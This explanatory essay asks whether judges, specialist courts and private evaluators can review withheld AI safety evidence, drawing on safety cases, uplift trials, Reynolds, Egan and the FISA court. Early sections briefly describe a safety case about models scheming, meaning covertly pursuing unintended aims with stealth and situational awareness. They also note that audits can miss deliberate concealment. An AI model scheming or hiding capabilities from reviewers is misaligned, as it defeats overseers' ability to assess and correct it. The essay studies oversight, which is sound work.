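# Can courts and specialist bodies competently review security-sensitive AI evidence?

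## The evidence, the reviewers and what competence requires

Security-sensitive AI evidence is information about an AI system whose disclosure could cause harm, whether or not a government has classified it. Examples include test results on whether a model helps people make weapons and descriptions of the defences around the model. AI companies rely on this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and governments rely on it when they bar a supplier or restrict an export. Both usually publish their conclusions but withhold some of the supporting evidence.

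Several kinds of reviewer may then have to judge whether the conclusion holds. Judges hear challenges from people harmed by a decision, and some specialist tribunals do similar work with members who know the subject. Regulators may have legal power to demand documents. Private evaluators normally work by agreement with the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms of these agreements, which leave the developer with considerable influence over a review's timing, scope and publication.

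### Three kinds of evidence

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest in turn on test results or other evidence. Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI companies have since written them into their safety policies. Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out its two branches. The first is that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and a sufficient grasp of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. A careful reader with no technical training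 can check that the conclusion follows from these claims. Judging whether severe harm requires both abilities takes knowledge of how large computer systems fail, and the outside reviewers doubted that both are required.

Engineers have long worried that such documents can become "paper safety", files that rubber-stamp a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in AI because developers' cases tend to argue from tests run at release. An aircraft's safety comes from engineering choices made throughout its development, and a flight test is only one part of the argument that it is safe. A reviewer who receives only the final test results learns little about such choices.

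A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion that a model can or cannot give material help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Testers usually look for "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines, for safety research, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. A model that recites a dangerous fact adds little if a web search would find it, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) urges testers to measure how far a model extends what people can do with conventional tools. This is hard to measure because nobody can ethically run a live trial of an attack, so testers use stand-in tasks. Their tests have also often had few participants. The studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include laboratory trials with eight and ten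 people.

Some findings are statements of doubt. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against misuse for weapons development because, as it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. A reviewer of that decision would have to ask whether the doubt was reasonable, and a company can defend that much more easily than a claim that the model is dangerous.

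The remaining kind of evidence is the reasons for a restricted access decision, which is a decision to give a model, or evidence about it, only to chosen users and not to the public. These reasons generally start from a dangerous-capability finding and include judgements about which users are trustworthy and how well the safeguards would hold. Outsiders cannot easily check them because they have no access to the model and so cannot test it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a 186-page risk report it wrote itself, that it had developed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5.

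### Why parts of the evidence stay secret

Formal classification is the most familiar reason evidence is security-sensitive. Reagan explains in *Keeping Government Secrets* (2013), a guide for federal judges, that US officials classify information by the damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only people with clearance and a need to know may see it.

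Much AI evidence is hazardous even though it isn't classified. For example, a company's list of prompts that defeat its safeguards would be useful to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models, meaning their accounts of how someone might use an AI model to cause that kind of harm. Protecting trade secrets is another reason to withhold evidence, as is protecting the model itself. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, has the model, so a company has reason to keep the details of how it stores and defends them secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, names legal restrictions, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting its risk reports.

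These grounds justify keeping evidence from different people. An attack method that would endanger the public if published can be shown to one vetted reviewer in a secure room with little danger. Anthropic's policy reflects this distinction. When a report goes to full external review, the company promises to withhold from the reviewers only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to preserve its legal rights, and it expressly rules out redacting something merely because it is sensitive. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. Classification is less flexible, since a company may not give classified information to a scientist who lacks clearance, however expert.

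The author of a report also chooses what to redact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one incident that Anthropic removed entirely from a risk report. Anthropic had asked one of its own Claude models to review the report, and the model ranked the incident among the most informative about alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It also suggested that Anthropic could have included a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

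### What "competence" means

People who call judges incompetent in this field and people who defend them often mean different things by competence. It can refer to expertise, access, challenge or power to act. Expertise is the ability to understand the evidence and find its weaknesses, and access is the ability to see it, test it and ask about it. Challenge means that someone with an opposing interest contests the evidence before the reviewer, and power to act means that the reviewer can do something about the result. A virologist without a clearance may have expertise but no access, while a judge with the whole secret file may lack the expertise to assess it.

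How much expertise a reviewer needs depends on the task. In *de novo* review, the US term for deciding afresh, the reviewer reaches their own conclusion about, say, whether a model helps people build weapons. Judicial review is normally narrower. In Britain, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how a public body made its decision, and the court does not substitute the decision it thinks correct. US law has several tests, summarised by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation consistent with its evidence. After certain formal hearings, it looks for substantial evidence, which despite its name is a low threshold, requiring only evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough for the conclusion.

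Checking that a decision was reasoned and lawful takes less technical knowledge than deciding afresh, because a judge can spot a gap between the evidence and the explanation without choosing between rival theories of virology. The judge still needs some technical knowledge, since a judge who cannot read a margin of error will not notice that an agency has misread one. A US court normally works from the administrative record, the file of material on which the agency based its decision, so the judge will not normally see the transcripts of a company's tests if the agency never obtained them.

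Deference means giving weight to the decision-maker's judgment instead of deciding afresh. In security cases, courts commonly justify it by saying that officials know more about threats than judges do. The degree of deference varies. When the US government claims that evidence is a state secret, for example, courts owe the claim some deference but must also evaluate it independently, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The State Secrets Privilege*. A judge who fully understood the technical evidence might still defer, so a deferential ruling is weak evidence that the judge could not follow it.

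US federal judges have better access than most outside scientists. According to Reagan, they automatically have access to the classified information they need to resolve a case, though their law clerks must obtain clearances and no court can overrule the classification. Private evaluators have only the access they negotiate. Brundage and colleagues describe a basic audit in which the auditor spends a few weeks with the system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. This audit can catch dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment or abilities that only skilled prompting would reveal.

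Courts that handle secret material use two procedures that are easy to confuse. A judge who reviews evidence *in camera* reads it in private. Evidence is *ex parte* when one side presents it without the other side seeing or answering it. An *in camera* hearing can still be contested, because US lawyers may hold clearances for material that their own clients cannot see. When evidence is presented *ex parte*, the judge has to think of the objections alone.

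The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* brings most of these terms together. It governs court challenges to certain orders that exclude a supplier from government purchasing because of a supply-chain security risk. The government must file an administrative record containing the information on which the official relied. The supplier receives the unclassified part, apart from privileged or otherwise protected material, while the classified part goes only to the court, *ex parte* and *in camera*. The court must set the order aside if it is arbitrary or capricious, or if it lacks "substantial support" in the record or in the classified information. A supplier can therefore lose because of material it has never read. Under US export-control rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* permits the government to submit classified material in the same way but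 does not require it.

Reviewers' power to act varies just as much. A US court can strike down an agency's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*, it can also order an agency to act if the agency has unlawfully failed to do so, but it cannot tell the agency how to act. A British public body that loses a judicial review may be free to make the same decision again lawfully. Private evaluators have even less power. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with the help of non-public material and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could publish that opinion, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for the model.

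### An invented example: 80 novices and one hazardous task

The figures in this example are invented. A company recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and assigns them at random to two groups of 40. Both groups attempt the same hazardous task, one with an AI model's help and one without it. Twelve people (30%) complete it with the model and six (15%) without, a difference of 15 percentage points.

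Anyone who has the totals can work out how uncertain that difference is. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if the company repeated the test, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.092, or about 9 points.

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, runs from roughly −3 to +33 percentage points. (Over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference.) The result is therefore consistent with the model slightly lowering the novices' success rate, having no effect, or raising it by as much as 33 points. A company that cited the test as proof of safety would be overclaiming, and so would an agency that cited it as proof that the model doubles the danger. A judge can see both mistakes without knowing any biology. A statistician could add that the test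 was too small, because the company would have needed about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed.

The reviewer cannot tell from the totals how the 18 successes came about. That requires access to the task instructions, the grading rules, and the transcripts and computer logs. Suppose the logs show that two of the six successful people in the unaided group had secretly used a chatbot. Without those two, the difference rises to about 19 points and the interval runs from +2 to +37, which no longer includes zero. A careful reviewer would then ask whether any unsuccessful people in that group had cheated too, because removing only the successful cheaters biases the comparison.

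Real trials contain details of this sort. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, the investigators also lowered the threshold for success in the virus-production task to a fifth of its original level, citing experimental constraints. It is reassuring that they made this change before knowing the groups, but a reviewer could not establish that from the success rates.

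Giving reviewers access to evidence can reveal things that its holder has missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched its test transcripts for incidents involving unintended internet access, but overlooked a set that contained a further incident. Its staff found that set only while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A reviewer with the right to see that many transcripts would gain little from it without the tools and staff to search them.

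A reviewer needs subject knowledge to judge whether a task resembles a real step towards harm. Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect one. They also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biological problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The results are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out at a bench are different skills. To judge which skill a novice would need AI's help with to make a weapon, a reviewer must know the work and have seen the tasks.

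## The claim that judges are not competent in security matters

American courts often accept the government's word on national security, and a common justification is that judges know too little about the subject to question it. Meese and Stimson (2019) argue this strongly in *The Supreme Court Goes to War*, writing that most Supreme Court justices never served in the military or the intelligence services and don't get the routine intelligence briefings that executive officials receive. They add that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives the Court no part in deciding when or how to use force.

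These are three different complaints. The one about military service concerns judges' expertise, and the one about briefings concerns their access to information, which the government could grant. The one about the commander in chief concerns authority, and it would hold even if every justice had military experience. People who call judges incompetent often confuse the three, and the leading American case on secret evidence shows why it helps to distinguish them.

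### An accident report that no judge read

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government for negligence. The widows asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that handing over the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the surviving crew about anything unclassified.

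The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide whether they were privileged. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court upheld the judgment, but the Supreme Court reversed it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

The government had argued that heads of departments could withhold any document from a court if they thought the public interest required it. The justices declined to rule on that claim and set a narrower test. Under that test, a judge should uphold the privilege if all the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. How hard the judge should probe depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. Once satisfied that the danger exists, the judge should not insist on reading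 the document, even alone in chambers. The Court thought the widows' need was weak because they had not taken up the offer to question the crew. It wrote that control over evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers", but it then relied on those officers' sworn statements. The widows settled soon afterwards for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

The Court in *Reynolds* was concerned that showing a secret to anyone, including a judge, puts it at risk. Its reasoning does not depend on judges being unable to understand an accident report. Later readers have sometimes attributed claims to the opinion that it does not make. For example, *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (Trenga, 2018) cites *Reynolds* for the phrase that courts are "ill-equipped" to become steeped in foreign intelligence, but the phrase does not appear in the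 opinion.

### Two readings of the same document

Early in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned on the internet that the government had declassified its records of military air accidents. She ordered the file on her father's crash and found that it was mostly about engines. The investigators thought a broken exhaust part had probably started the fire. They also concluded that the bomber was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had failed to comply with two technical orders. The widows had needed this kind of evidence to prove negligence.

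Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress who had written a book on the case, told the Senate that the documents contain no state secrets and that the Court "was misled by the executive branch and allowed itself to be misled" (*Statement by Louis Fisher*, 2008). The Los Angeles Times editorial *Government's Ugly Secret* took the same view and added that the file exposed the Air Force's failure to make needed repairs to its B-29s.

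The government reads the file differently. The Department of Justice's 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States* pointed out that the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and said its projects needed aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The flight was part of Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless guided weapon, and the Air Force feared that such details could lead to further disclosures about the project. The report also described the work needed to fix the B-29's engine trouble. In 2004 a federal trial judge accepted that details of these fixes could have helped an enemy, and that officials at the time could judge the danger better than anyone could with hindsight.

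The details about the squadron and its aircraft take up very little of the file, and a judge could have struck them out. The engine material is harder to deal with, because the widows needed it and the government says it was sensitive too. But the Department of Justice also told the Supreme Court that it knew of no indication that the fact of engine fires in B-29s was classified at the time of the trial. Both positions may be right, since a list of repairs would be more useful to an enemy than the fact that engines caught fire. If that fact was not secret, though, Kirkpatrick could probably have given the widows the substance of the report without its technical detail, had the government let him read it.

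The families asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to correct its judgment, and it refused. They then sued for "fraud upon the court", a ground for reopening the case, which had ended half a century earlier. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005), writing for the Third Circuit appeals court, required them to show an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was directed at the court and deceived it. Because the families accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not be interpreted as truthful.

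The case then depended on what Finletter meant by "its". He had written that the airplane carried confidential equipment and that any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would do harm. The families took "its" to mean the equipment, about which the report revealed almost nothing. Aldisert thought it more naturally meant the airplane, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the claim covered the B-29's engines, so it could have been true, and the families lost.

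The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the report contained military secrets. Aldisert wrote in a footnote that deciding this would require some deference, because nobody can now be sure what information a Soviet spy would have wanted. *Herring* is poor evidence that the secrecy was justified, but it does not support the charge that officials lied. It does show that a court can do little about a doubtful secrecy claim once the case is over, which is a reason for a judge to examine the document when the claim is first made.

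### The argument from *Egan*, step by step

The fullest version of the argument that judges are not competent in security matters comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a security clearance to a civilian worker at a submarine base, and he lost his job as a result. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial.

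The claim rests on four points. A security decision is a prediction about what a person or a foreign power might do. The information behind it is scattered, so a detail that looks harmless to an outsider may matter to someone who knows the rest. People can die if the decision is wrong. Finally, the Constitution gives such decisions to the president.

Security decisions often depend on predictions. No evidence can prove that a worker will never betray a secret, so a judge who demanded proof would always rule against the government. But predictions rest on present facts, and judges routinely assess facts. Spaulding, Bellinger and colleagues argue in *The National Security Case for Judicial Review* (2026) that courts can decide whether the underlying facts exist and whether the government has drawn rational inferences from them.

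In the wartime cases over the treatment of Japanese Americans, courts did not check the government's security claims. As Fisher recounts, the government told federal courts that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy ships off the Pacific coast, although the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had already disproved this. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to alert the Supreme Court, but others watered it down until the justices could not have understood it. A judge would have needed no military training to follow the FBI's finding, but the justices did not have the document, and nobody on the other side knew enough to ask for it.

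Officials' predictions can also be wrong. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US policy in Vietnam. Kwoka's *The Procedural Exceptionalism of National Security Secrecy* (2017) describes how Solicitor General Erwin Griswold gave the justices a sealed brief listing the eleven most dangerous items. He lost the case, and in 1989 he admitted in a newspaper article that he knew of no sign that publishing the papers had endangered the country. But such stories are a skewed sample, because unfounded secrecy claims are exposed when the documents come out, while well-founded ones may stay hidden for decades. Nobody outside government can therefore calculate how often officials are right.

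The Congressional Research Service explains that, under the mosaic theory, judges are not equipped to tell which innocuous pieces of information would together reveal a secret, and that some courts have therefore hesitated to release even redacted documents. The same problem could arise with AI evidence. A log of failed attempts to misuse a model may look useless to a judge, but an attacker could learn from it what to try next.

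Judges do face this difficulty, but largely because they lack access to information. An official who knows the rest of the mosaic can describe it to the judge in private. In *Reynolds* the government eventually named the missing piece, Project Banshee, and could have told Judge Kirkpatrick about it at the time. The mosaic theory is harder to answer when officials themselves cannot say what an adversary already knows. That uncertainty justifies giving them a generous margin for error, but they should still have to explain their decisions. Otherwise they could withhold every document, since any fact might be part of some mosaic.

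**Grave consequences.** A published secret cannot be made secret again, whereas someone who wrongly loses a lawsuit may later receive compensation. That is a good reason for any judge to be cautious, even one who was a weapons scientist. How much caution it justifies depends on what the judge is about to do. Meese and Stimson have in mind rulings such as *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which let prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenge their detention and which Justice Antonin Scalia predicted would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". A judge who reads an accident report in chambers is taking a far smaller risk. Deferring too readily also causes harm, as it did to the Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War.

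The last step concerns constitutional authority rather than ability. If the Constitution gives a decision to the president alone, judges must stay out of it however well trained they are, but that does not show they are unable to follow a technical report. If judges defer only because officials know more, the reason for deferring weakens whenever a court can get the same knowledge or the officials have not used theirs. Meese and Stimson move between these two arguments within a few sentences, which makes their case seem harder to answer than it is.

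The argument from authority is also limited because Congress shares responsibility for national security. Even *Egan* describes courts as reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions unless Congress has provided otherwise, which it has done several times.

### The help that judges already have

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. In 1974 Congress amended it, over President Gerald Ford's veto, to have courts decide afresh whether a record is properly classified and to let them read the record in private when doing so. Congress would be unlikely to have given judges this job if it had thought them incapable of assessing secrets.

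Under the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980, the judge in a criminal trial decides which secrets the defence may use. The government may offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts instead of the original document. If the judge finds the substitute unfair and the government still refuses to disclose, the judge can dismiss the charge. Judges therefore have to understand a secret well enough to decide whether a summary is a fair substitute for it.

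In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court explained why civil cases work differently from criminal ones. A government that prosecutes someone has a duty to see justice done, so it may not convict them while withholding evidence that could help the defence. In a civil suit, the government is only a defendant and has consented to be sued on its own terms. This distinction rests on fairness and consent, not on how well judges understand classified documents, since the same federal judges hear both kinds of case.

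Judges can also get expert help. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow them to appoint their own expert witness, whom both sides may question. They may also appoint a special master, an outsider who sorts through evidence or reports on it to the court. When the *Washington Post* sought Pentagon records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the judge faced thousands of pages and appointed a special master with a security clearance to select a sample for him to examine. The government objected, but a federal appeals court let the appointment stand in 1988.

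The weak point of this arrangement is that the executive decides who gets a clearance. *Egan* makes a refusal very hard to challenge, so the government has considerable influence over who may advise a judge about its own classified evidence. The problem largely disappears when the evidence is sensitive but unclassified, as many AI companies' test results are. A judge can then bring in a virologist or a machine-learning researcher under a confidentiality order without the government's permission. An expert still costs money and takes time, and may have ties to one of the few companies in the field.

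Some former officials who protected government secrets think judges can do this work. Fisher quotes William Webster, a former federal judge who led both the FBI and the CIA, as saying that judges are better qualified than executive officials to balance the risks of disclosure against the interests of justice. The sixteen signers of the February 2026 statement include a former general counsel of the National Security Agency and two former judges of the US surveillance court, a specialist court that meets in secret. Another signer, Peter Keisler, headed the Justice Department division that defended the government in *Herring*.

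Spaulding and colleagues cite the many security cases that courts have decided, along with CIPA and the surveillance court, as proof that judges are competent. This record shows that judges can handle secret material and reach a decision, but not that they decide correctly, which is hard to establish for the same reason that officials' mistakes are hard to count. Spaulding and colleagues also concede that the executive has greater expertise and better information. Their argument is more persuasive because they ask for less than a fresh decision by the judge.

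### Why judges defer even when the law tells them not to

Kwoka compared civil suits, criminal prosecutions, administrative hearings and FOIA cases and found that judges handle secrecy claims in much the same way in all of them. This suggests that judges do not defer only because the law requires it. If they did, they would defer less under FOIA, where Congress told them to decide afresh, than in state-secrets cases. When someone claims an ordinary privilege, such as the one between lawyer and client, courts let the parties contest the claim as far as possible, and the judge examines it more actively where they cannot. When the claim concerns national security, courts tend to stop the parties from contesting it and also curtail the judge's own inquiry.

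In 2012 a trial judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified trade document because the agency had not properly supported its classification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?*, the government's lawyer argued on appeal that courts should defer to any agency declaration that is logical and plausible. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, asked whether that would cover "100 percent of the cases". The lawyer answered that the executive would not submit an illogical or implausible declaration. The lawyer also questioned whether the 1974 amendments could change the deference that the Constitution requires, and Kavanaugh agreed that this was a difficult question for predictions of harm. The appeals court reversed the order.

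Kwoka attributes the pattern to heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use to make hard decisions, which she argues keep judges from engaging fully with secrecy claims. This might happen to a judge who hears a grave warning from a senior official and no reply from anyone who has read the file. She therefore thinks that stricter legal standards and appeals to judges to be braver will probably fail. She would instead change what judges hear, for example by having a security-cleared advocate argue against the government.

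Her other remedy is to make the government, rather than the claimant, bear the consequences of secrecy. If the claimant has made a sufficient initial case and the government says secrecy prevents a full hearing, a court could treat the disputed facts as established against the government. Kirkpatrick did something similar to the Air Force. The widows would have been paid and the report would have stayed secret, which seems tolerable when only money is at stake. The remedy works less well when the government wants to keep a dangerous supplier out of its computer networks, because keeping the evidence secret might mean letting the supplier in.

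The sameness that Kwoka found could also arise because judges everywhere notice the same gap in their knowledge and sensibly defer. Trenga, a federal judge in Virginia, interviewed 31 other federal judges about state secrets, and his findings count somewhat against this explanation. The judges differed widely in how closely they would examine a secrecy claim, and their backgrounds did not explain the differences. Judges with more experience, particularly of national security cases, were more inclined to probe. If the material were beyond them, experience should have taught them to defer. But experience may have made them more confident without making them more skilled. The interviews recorded what judges said about their approach, and nobody could check whether those who probed further got more cases right.

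### Should deference follow expertise?

Two recent Supreme Court decisions differ on how far judges may doubt the government's stated reasons. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a presidential order restricting entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. It asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the government's stated security aim. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court compared this explanation with the agency's record, concluded that it "seems to have been contrived", and did not let the decision to add the question stand.

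The two rulings conflict when an agency cites national security but its own record suggests another motive. Under the approach in *Hawaii*, a plausible reason may be enough, whereas *Commerce* requires a genuine one. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (2026), an article prompted by the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, proposes a way to reconcile them. A judge would first ask whether the government has made an operational decision, such as which software to use in a weapons system, or imposed a legal penalty, and then whether the security reason fits the consequence and is supported by the record. Courts would still defer to operational decisions and to clearance decisions like the one in *Egan*, but they would examine penalties as closely as the Court examined the census question in *Commerce*.

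This approach has the merit of tying deference to officials' greater expertise. An official who knows more about sabotage than a judge does has no similar advantage in deciding whether a colleague's public statements reveal a wish to punish a critic. Justice Clarence Thomas raised the main objection in his dissent in *Commerce*, warning that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith. Confining judges to the record partly answers this objection. In some AI cases, however, operations and penalties will be hard to distinguish. A ban on exporting a model, for example, rests on a prediction about what foreign users would do with it and also places a heavy burden on the company that made it.

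The proposal would not have helped the widows in *Reynolds* either, because a test for pretext catches only officials whose reasons conflict with their own paperwork. The record there consisted of consistent sworn statements, and nothing in it suggested a hidden motive. Only someone who read the accident report could have seen how little it had to do with secret electronics.

Spaulding and colleagues propose that judges examine how the government made its decision. Courts can defer more when the government shows that experts led a thorough process, and should be sceptical when the process was hasty or opaque. A judge with no technical training can find out which specialists an agency consulted, what they advised and whether the official who made the decision read their advice. But an agency that knows judges will inspect its process can assemble an impressive file around a decision it has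 already made, a danger engineers call paper safety.

AI complicates all of these proposals because they assume somebody in government understands the basis of the decision. The law professor Ashley Deeks questions that assumption in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Classification already makes national security decisions a black box to outsiders. When an agency relies on an AI system to pick out threats in drone footage, for example, it puts a second box inside the first, because even the system's programmers generally cannot see why it reached a particular result. Deeks notes that courts largely defer on security matters, and she looks for additional checks elsewhere, including a law governing high-risk uses, a permanent congressional committee on AI with expert staff, and pressure from allies and technology companies.

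Her argument weakens the case for deferring to officials' expertise. An analyst who has studied a foreign army for twenty years can explain a prediction to a judge in private, and the judge has reason to give it weight. An official who passes on a machine's recommendation may have little to add to it. The official can still know how often the machine was wrong in testing and whether the tests resembled the conditions in which the agency used it. A judge could reasonably ask for those test results before deferring, and might need a court-appointed expert to interpret them.

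## The US surveillance court: expert judges who hear one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a good test of whether access and experience are enough, because its judges read highly classified evidence and see the same kinds of case for years. Spaulding and colleagues count the court in judges' favour. But it usually hears only from the government, and two well-documented failures help to show how much that matters.

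Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes two different jobs the court now does. When the government wants to monitor a particular target inside the United States, it must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court instead approves a set of procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose foreign targets abroad without asking the court about each one. They collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year this way, according to Michigan Public (2026). To review these procedures,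 a judge must understand how a very large technical system works, whereas a wiretap application mostly raises questions of fact about one person.

### From the agency to the judge

When an FBI agent wants to wiretap a suspected spy, Justice Department lawyers turn the agent's facts into an application. An agent swears that it is accurate, a senior official certifies that the wiretap is meant to gather foreign intelligence, and the attorney general or a deputy approves the application. Judge Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the remaining steps in a July 2013 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government normally sends the court a draft at least a week before it needs an answer. One of the court's staff lawyers reads the draft, questions the government and writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week. The judge may approve the application, ask for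 more information, insist on changes or hold a hearing. The chief justice chooses the court's eleven judges from sitting federal trial judges, for terms of up to seven years.

The target is absent because a spy who heard about the application would stop using the phone. A judge also hears only the government before approving an ordinary criminal wiretap, but a defendant in an ordinary case can usually read the application and challenge it before trial. Most FISA targets never learn of the surveillance, and the few whom the government prosecutes do not see the application either. In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show a FISA application to a defendant's security-cleared lawyers, but an appeals court reversed the order. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the reversal but pointed out how hard it is for defendants to prove that an application contains falsehoods when they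 can't read it.

Communications companies can object to orders they receive, though they rarely do. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance rules, says Yahoo refused to comply with one in 2008, during a gap between two surveillance laws. The court ruled the order was still valid and made Yahoo obey. A company can argue about the law, but it knows little about why the government chose a target.

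Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. It denied 11 of the more than 33,900 applications the government filed between 1979 and 2012. Walton replied that this count misses the applications that the government changed or withdrew after questions from the court. His staff kept a tally for three months in 2013 and found that 24.4% of the matters submitted changed substantively because of the court's inquiries or action. This suggests that the applications were read carefully, but it doesn't show whether the questions caught the worst problems, since the staff could ask only about the material they had.

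### A technical fact that the judges did not know

Under Section 702, the National Security Agency (NSA) gets most of its internet messages from the companies that run email and similar services. In 2011 it took about 9% from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, a method known as upstream collection. The equipment searched for a target's email address or a similar identifier, and also picked up messages between other people that mentioned the address.

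The judges had approved upstream collection on the understanding that the equipment picked out individual messages. In May 2011 the government told them that the equipment copied whole "transactions", which are bundles of data that cross the network as one unit and may hold one message or many. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, the service may send a screenful of messages at once. If one of them contained the target's address, the NSA received them all, including any that Americans had sent to each other. The equipment generally could not tell a bundle of several messages from a single message.

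Judge John Bates questioned the government for months before he ruled. To answer him, NSA staff read a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million that the agency had collected upstream in six months. About a tenth held more than one message. In his opinion of 3 October 2011, Bates used the sample to estimate that the NSA acquired between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions a year that included at least one message sent wholly within the United States. It might also be acquiring 46,000 single domestic messages a year. The upper total of 56,000 is about 0.2% of a year's upstream transactions, and the government stressed how small that share was. Bates answered that the absolute number also mattered and was very large.

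He ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The government had 30 days to correct them or stop collecting the bundles. On 30 November Bates approved new rules that required the agency to set apart the bundles most likely to contain Americans' messages, let only specially trained analysts examine them, and delete upstream data after two years instead of five. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mention a target, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 Act forbids such collection without exception.

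Bates handled the engineering and the statistics well once he had them, but for three years the government had given the court a wrong description of the system. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The judges had the power to ask how the equipment worked, but no particular reason to. A network engineer might well have asked, because anyone who builds such equipment has to decide what unit of data it will copy, so some of the failure was due to a lack of expertise. An opposing lawyer without an engineer's help would probably have missed the point too, since the government's description made sense to a layperson.

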